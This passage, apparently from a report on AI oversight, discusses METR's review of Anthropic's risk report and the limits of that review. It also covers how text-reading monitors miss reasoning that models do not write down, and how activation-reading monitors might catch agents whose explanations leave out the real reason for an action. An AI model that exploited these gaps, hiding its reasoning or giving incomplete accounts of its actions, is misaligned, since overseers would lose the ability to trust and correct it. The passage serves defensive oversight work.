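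Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact it, but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during the company's review. The more important limit is that METR worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes Claude's own review of the assessment. METR and Claude could both criticize the reasoning, but neither could learn from the report about an incident it omitted. METR expects different terms for future reviews. The fourth cybersecurity incident is a good argument for giving evaluators the underlying transcripts, because just preparing transcripts for METR exposed a gap.

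### Monitors that read a model's activations

Transcripts may also become less informative. Many monitors read a model's outputs and the reasoning it writes before answering, but more capable models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Several monitors that read the same text would all miss a step that the model never wrote down.

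Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of neural networks, is therefore putting more effort into monitors that read activations, as the detector AcMAS does. Tools that translate activations into text already underlie some of Anthropic's production monitors, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the primary line of defence.

Such a monitor provides evidence that doesn't depend on what the agent writes. It could be most useful when an agent's explanation leaves out the real reason for an action. It would help less with an honest mistake. If an agent believes a false reading from a monitoring service, its activations may accurately reflect that belief, and someone would still have to check the reading against another source.
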